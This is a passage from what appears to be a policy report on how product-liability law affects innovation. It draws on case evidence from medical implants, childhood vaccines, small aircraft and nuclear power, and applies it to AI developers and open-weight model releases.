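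Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, though they could not fully subtract the injuries those devices would have caused. The loss of innovation still looks harmful, because patents fell among companies of every size and at every level of value. We would not expect such a broad decline if lawsuits had removed only the dangerous or worthless ideas.

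DuPont's experience is also a warning about reasonable-care liability in particular, because a careful company can be sued even if, as the standard's defenders point out, it owes no damages. DuPont paid no damages in the cases it won at trial, but it had to defend itself hundreds of times. Early dismissal would have helped it more than a clear definition of reasonable care.

Suing manufacturers had a narrower effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large group of lawsuits over one type of device, typically for about seven years, its yearly chance of applying to sell a new device of that type fell from 37% to roughly 22%. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Companies did not slow down in other types of device, and they filed as many patents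 as before. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

Part of the delay may have been tactical, since lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit. Plaintiffs may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. If companies waited for this reason, the lawsuits temporarily discouraged improvements they were meant to encourage.

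The same study supports Ramakrishnan's worry that companies have reason to keep quiet about danger. For about twenty years, the Food and Drug Administration let the makers of roughly 100 types of device send many injury and malfunction reports to a database that the public could not see. Reports made lawsuits more likely only when they were public. Laws requiring AI developers to disclose incidents could therefore lead to more lawsuits even without changing anyone's liability.

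### Childhood vaccines

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that innovative technologies very often have limited exposure to tort claims, and gives Covid vaccines and SpaceX launches as examples. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because legislators tend to protect technologies they already consider valuable. Changes in an existing industry after Congress limited its liability are more informative.

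By the early 1980s American parents were suing over the whooping-cough component of the combined DTP vaccine, which they blamed for brain damage. Suits rose from a handful a year in the late 1970s to about 250 in 1986. Several manufacturers left the market, and a shortage in late 1984 led federal officials to ask doctors to postpone booster doses. The private-market price of a dose rose from well under a dollar to more than $11, and one manufacturer attributed about $8 of that to lawsuits and insurance. Much of this money probably did not improve safety, because later research found little evidence that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage.

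The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 required injured families to apply first to a compensation scheme, funded by a tax on each dose, in which they did not have to prove fault. Families could still reject an award and sue, but on narrower grounds, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that the act barred claims over a vaccine's design.

After the 1986 act, vaccine supply became more stable and lawsuits fell sharply. A dose of DTP still cost around $10 in 1990, but $4.56 of that was the new tax. Galasso and Luo describe work by the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found that clinical trials of new vaccines rose about two and a half times after policy changes that made existing vaccines more profitable. The 1986 act was one of three changes she studied. The other two, a recommendation that all infants be vaccinated against hepatitis B and Medicare coverage of flu vaccination, increased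 demand, so the overall figure does not isolate the effect of liability.

Vaccine safety did not obviously get worse after the 1986 act removed most of the manufacturers' exposure to lawsuits. In the 1990s American doctors switched to a new whooping-cough vaccine with fewer side effects. Japan had used a vaccine of this kind since 1981, so the United States had not switched early under the old liability rules either. The act also required doctors to report suspected injuries and told federal officials to promote safer vaccines. Those measures, and advances in biology, may explain as much of the improvement as the change in liability does.

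### Small aircraft

Makers of small aircraft faced lawsuits over planes they had sold decades earlier. American shipments fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, and the industry's spending on claims and legal defence reached $210 million a year during the 1980s. Manufacturers blamed the lawsuits, but high interest rates, fuel prices and a surplus of used planes also kept buyers away. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended a manufacturer's liability for most accidents once a plane or part was 18 years old.

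Cessna resumed making small planes, and shipments rose to 2,816 by 2000. According to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*, Congress's auditors considered the act the "most significant contributor" to the recovery. They also credited a strong economy and the growing popularity of shared ownership. According to Warwick, the manufacturers' association reported that research investment had risen 150% within five years, but the association had lobbied for the act and wanted Congress to think it a success. Output was still less than a sixth of its 1978 level, and aircraft prices kept rising.

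Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that accidents became less likely once a plane reached 18 and nobody could sue its manufacturer. They compared planes just before and after that age. The manufacturer had settled a plane's design long before, so any sudden change had to come from its owner or pilot. Owners flew less often, and less often at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013) quotes a later estimate that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%.

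Viscusi cites research by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that associated state limits on liability with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. If people take more care when they cannot expect compensation, liability may prevent less harm than its supporters assume.

The aircraft study's finding applies poorly to an AI catastrophe, because a pilot can stay on the ground in bad weather but a hospital patient can do nothing about a cyberattack on the power grid. The study also provides little evidence about how liability affects the care manufacturers take in designing new planes, since they remained liable for a plane's first 18 years. The finding is more relevant to professionals who use AI tools and can check the answers.

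### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, companies that wanted to build nuclear reactors told Congress that they would not risk bankruptcy over a single accident. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Most of the experts consulted were reluctant to estimate how likely it was. Those who did put the yearly chance for each reactor anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, a wider disagreement than any in the surveys of AI risk.

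In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited total liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million. Private insurers covered $60 million of that and the government covered the rest. Later amendments replaced most of the government's share with a pool to which every reactor owner must contribute after a serious accident. The pool and private insurance now provide about $16 billion.

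After the Price-Anderson Act capped liability for nuclear accidents in 1957, nuclear power grew from almost none of the United States' electricity to about a fifth by the early 1990s. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1978, the trial judge had found that companies would probably not have completed the reactors at issue without the act. But the cap was not enough to keep the industry growing. Construction costs rose several-fold, and after 1978 utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years, although the cap was still in force.

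The effect on electricity prices was probably small. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the liability cap was worth about $600,000 a year per reactor, less than 1% of the cost of the reactor's electricity. An earlier academic estimate was above $20 million. The estimates differ partly because the value of a cap depends on how likely a very large accident is. Congress could pass the act without settling how likely such an accident was, but nobody could say how large a subsidy it had granted.

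No American reactor accident has come close to the cap. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Federal officials licensed and inspected every reactor throughout, so this record does not show that the cap was harmless. After Three Mile Island, the owners also set up their own inspection body, since another accident anywhere could have ruined them all. Trout expects AI companies to share a reputation in the same way, which would give them a reason to be careful even without the courts.

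### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The implant study is the most relevant of these to AI because a frontier developer is in DuPont's position. It supplies a general-purpose model to thousands of other businesses, many of them small and unable to pay a large judgment, and often cannot tell exactly what they will do with it. Galasso and Luo name AI as an industry in which suppliers could withdraw in the same way.

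Suppose a developer earns $3 million a year from small companies that use its model to design medicines, but expects lawsuits over their products to cost it $10 million a year. It might raise its price, but if the customers cannot pay, it will stop serving them. If their work is worth $500 million a year to patients and would cause $50 million of harm, society loses $450 million a year because the developer wanted to save $7 million, even if the developer continues all its own research.

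A rule like the 1998 act would protect chip makers and cloud companies in this situation but not the developer, because only the developer designs the model. Legislators could still let developers get cases dismissed quickly when a customer's mistake clearly caused the injury, without excusing developers who were careless in building the model.

AI developers differ from DuPont in two ways. First, implants were a trivial part of DuPont's business, whereas AI is the whole business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are unlikely to abandon it over lawsuits. They are more likely to restrict particular uses, for example by training a model to refuse questions about medicine doses. Researchers who counted only patents or new models would miss these restrictions. Second, Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that frontier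 developers are few and rich. They can afford to defend themselves, although their wealth also makes them attractive to sue.

Outsiders receive much of the benefit of a new model, so if liability discourages innovation, the total loss is larger than the company's lost profits. But outsiders also benefit from safety research. Trout notes that such research has large upfront costs and that much of its value goes to competitors, so companies tend to do too little of it. Liability gives them another reason to do it, much as malpractice suits created demand for safer instruments. The net effect on innovation therefore depends partly on whether a company can respond to a lawsuit by making its product safer. AI developers often can, unlike implant suppliers, which did not control the finished device.

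Liability for the largest disasters probably discourages little useful work, for the same reason that it does little to deter carelessness. The $50 billion developer in the earlier example had an expected liability of only $50 million, and few companies would cancel a model that might earn billions because of a liability that size. Ball thinks managers tend to ignore such extreme losses altogether. If he is right, a critic cannot easily argue both that catastrophic liability is too remote to make companies careful and that it will drive them out of the industry. Frequent, ordinary lawsuits are more likely to change which products companies offer.

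### What AI companies have done so far

Some executives already describe liability as an obstacle. In a 2025 interview quoted by Hyperdimensional, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the legal system would be the "one biggest rate limiter" on AI's power. He argued that nobody can deploy AI systems unless a person or company accepts responsibility for what the systems do. Microsoft's annual reports also tell investors that AI may expose it to liability. These warnings are weak evidence that liability discourages innovation, because companies list every serious risk to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and Microsoft kept spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

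Changes to products are better evidence. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. That November, Character.AI, which faced several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Both companies acted much faster than the device makers that put off new products for years, perhaps because changing software is cheap. Regulators and journalists were also pressing them, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

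It is also unclear whether Character.AI's decision to exclude teenagers shows liability discouraging innovation or working as intended. Some teenagers lost a pastime they enjoyed, and others were probably spared serious harm. Researchers would have to study what the excluded teenagers did instead to determine which effect was larger.

Threats to leave a state are less credible. A company generally cannot escape negligence law by moving its office, because injured people can often sue where the injury occurred and every American state recognises negligence claims. Moving abroad might make a judgment harder to collect, but a company that wants American customers would still have assets and contracts in the United States.

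### Models that nobody can recall

As Ball notes, developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, often cannot monitor how people use them or keep the safeguards in place. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block a dangerous use the day it learns of it, whereas a developer that has published its model can only warn people.

This makes open release the part of AI where liability is most likely to discourage something useful. Suppose a model creates $2 million a year in expected liability, and its developer could withdraw it from its own servers after one year if problems appeared. Publishing the model might mean ten years of exposure, or $20 million. Developers usually charge nothing for the download, so even if researchers and small companies would gain $500 million from the model, the developer has a reason to keep it private unless publication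 helps its business in some other way.

Irreversibility also strengthens the case for deterrence, because a developer who publishes a model cannot correct the mistake after learning more. If there is a 1% chance that the published model would help someone cause a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion, which outweighs the $500 million benefit. At 0.01%, the expected harm is only $10 million, and society should want the model published. The choice depends heavily on a probability that experts dispute. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier likely outweighed their added risks, but that this could change.

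Companies may be cautious about open release even without a special liability law. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, and Sam Altman explained that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. Before releasing the model that August, OpenAI tried to train a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to see what a criminal might achieve. Altman did not mention lawsuits, but a reasonable-care standard would encourage such tests. The delay of a few weeks did the public little harm.

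A smaller developer might not be able to afford such tests and might publish nothing. Users could then turn to open models from companies abroad, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, from which an American victim would struggle to collect damages. If they did, American liability would reduce domestic open research without doing much to reduce the danger. The implant study is a partial precedent, since American inventors cut back much more than their foreign competitors.

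Legislators could limit how long a developer can be held liable, as Congress did for aircraft manufacturers. A model that has been public for several years may add little danger if newer ones can do the same things better, so ending liability then might sacrifice little deterrence. But a plane's faults have usually appeared by the time it has flown for 18 years, whereas people may still find new uses for an old model by connecting it to better tools. A time limit also would not reduce liability in the first months after publication, when the developer knows least about how people will use the model.
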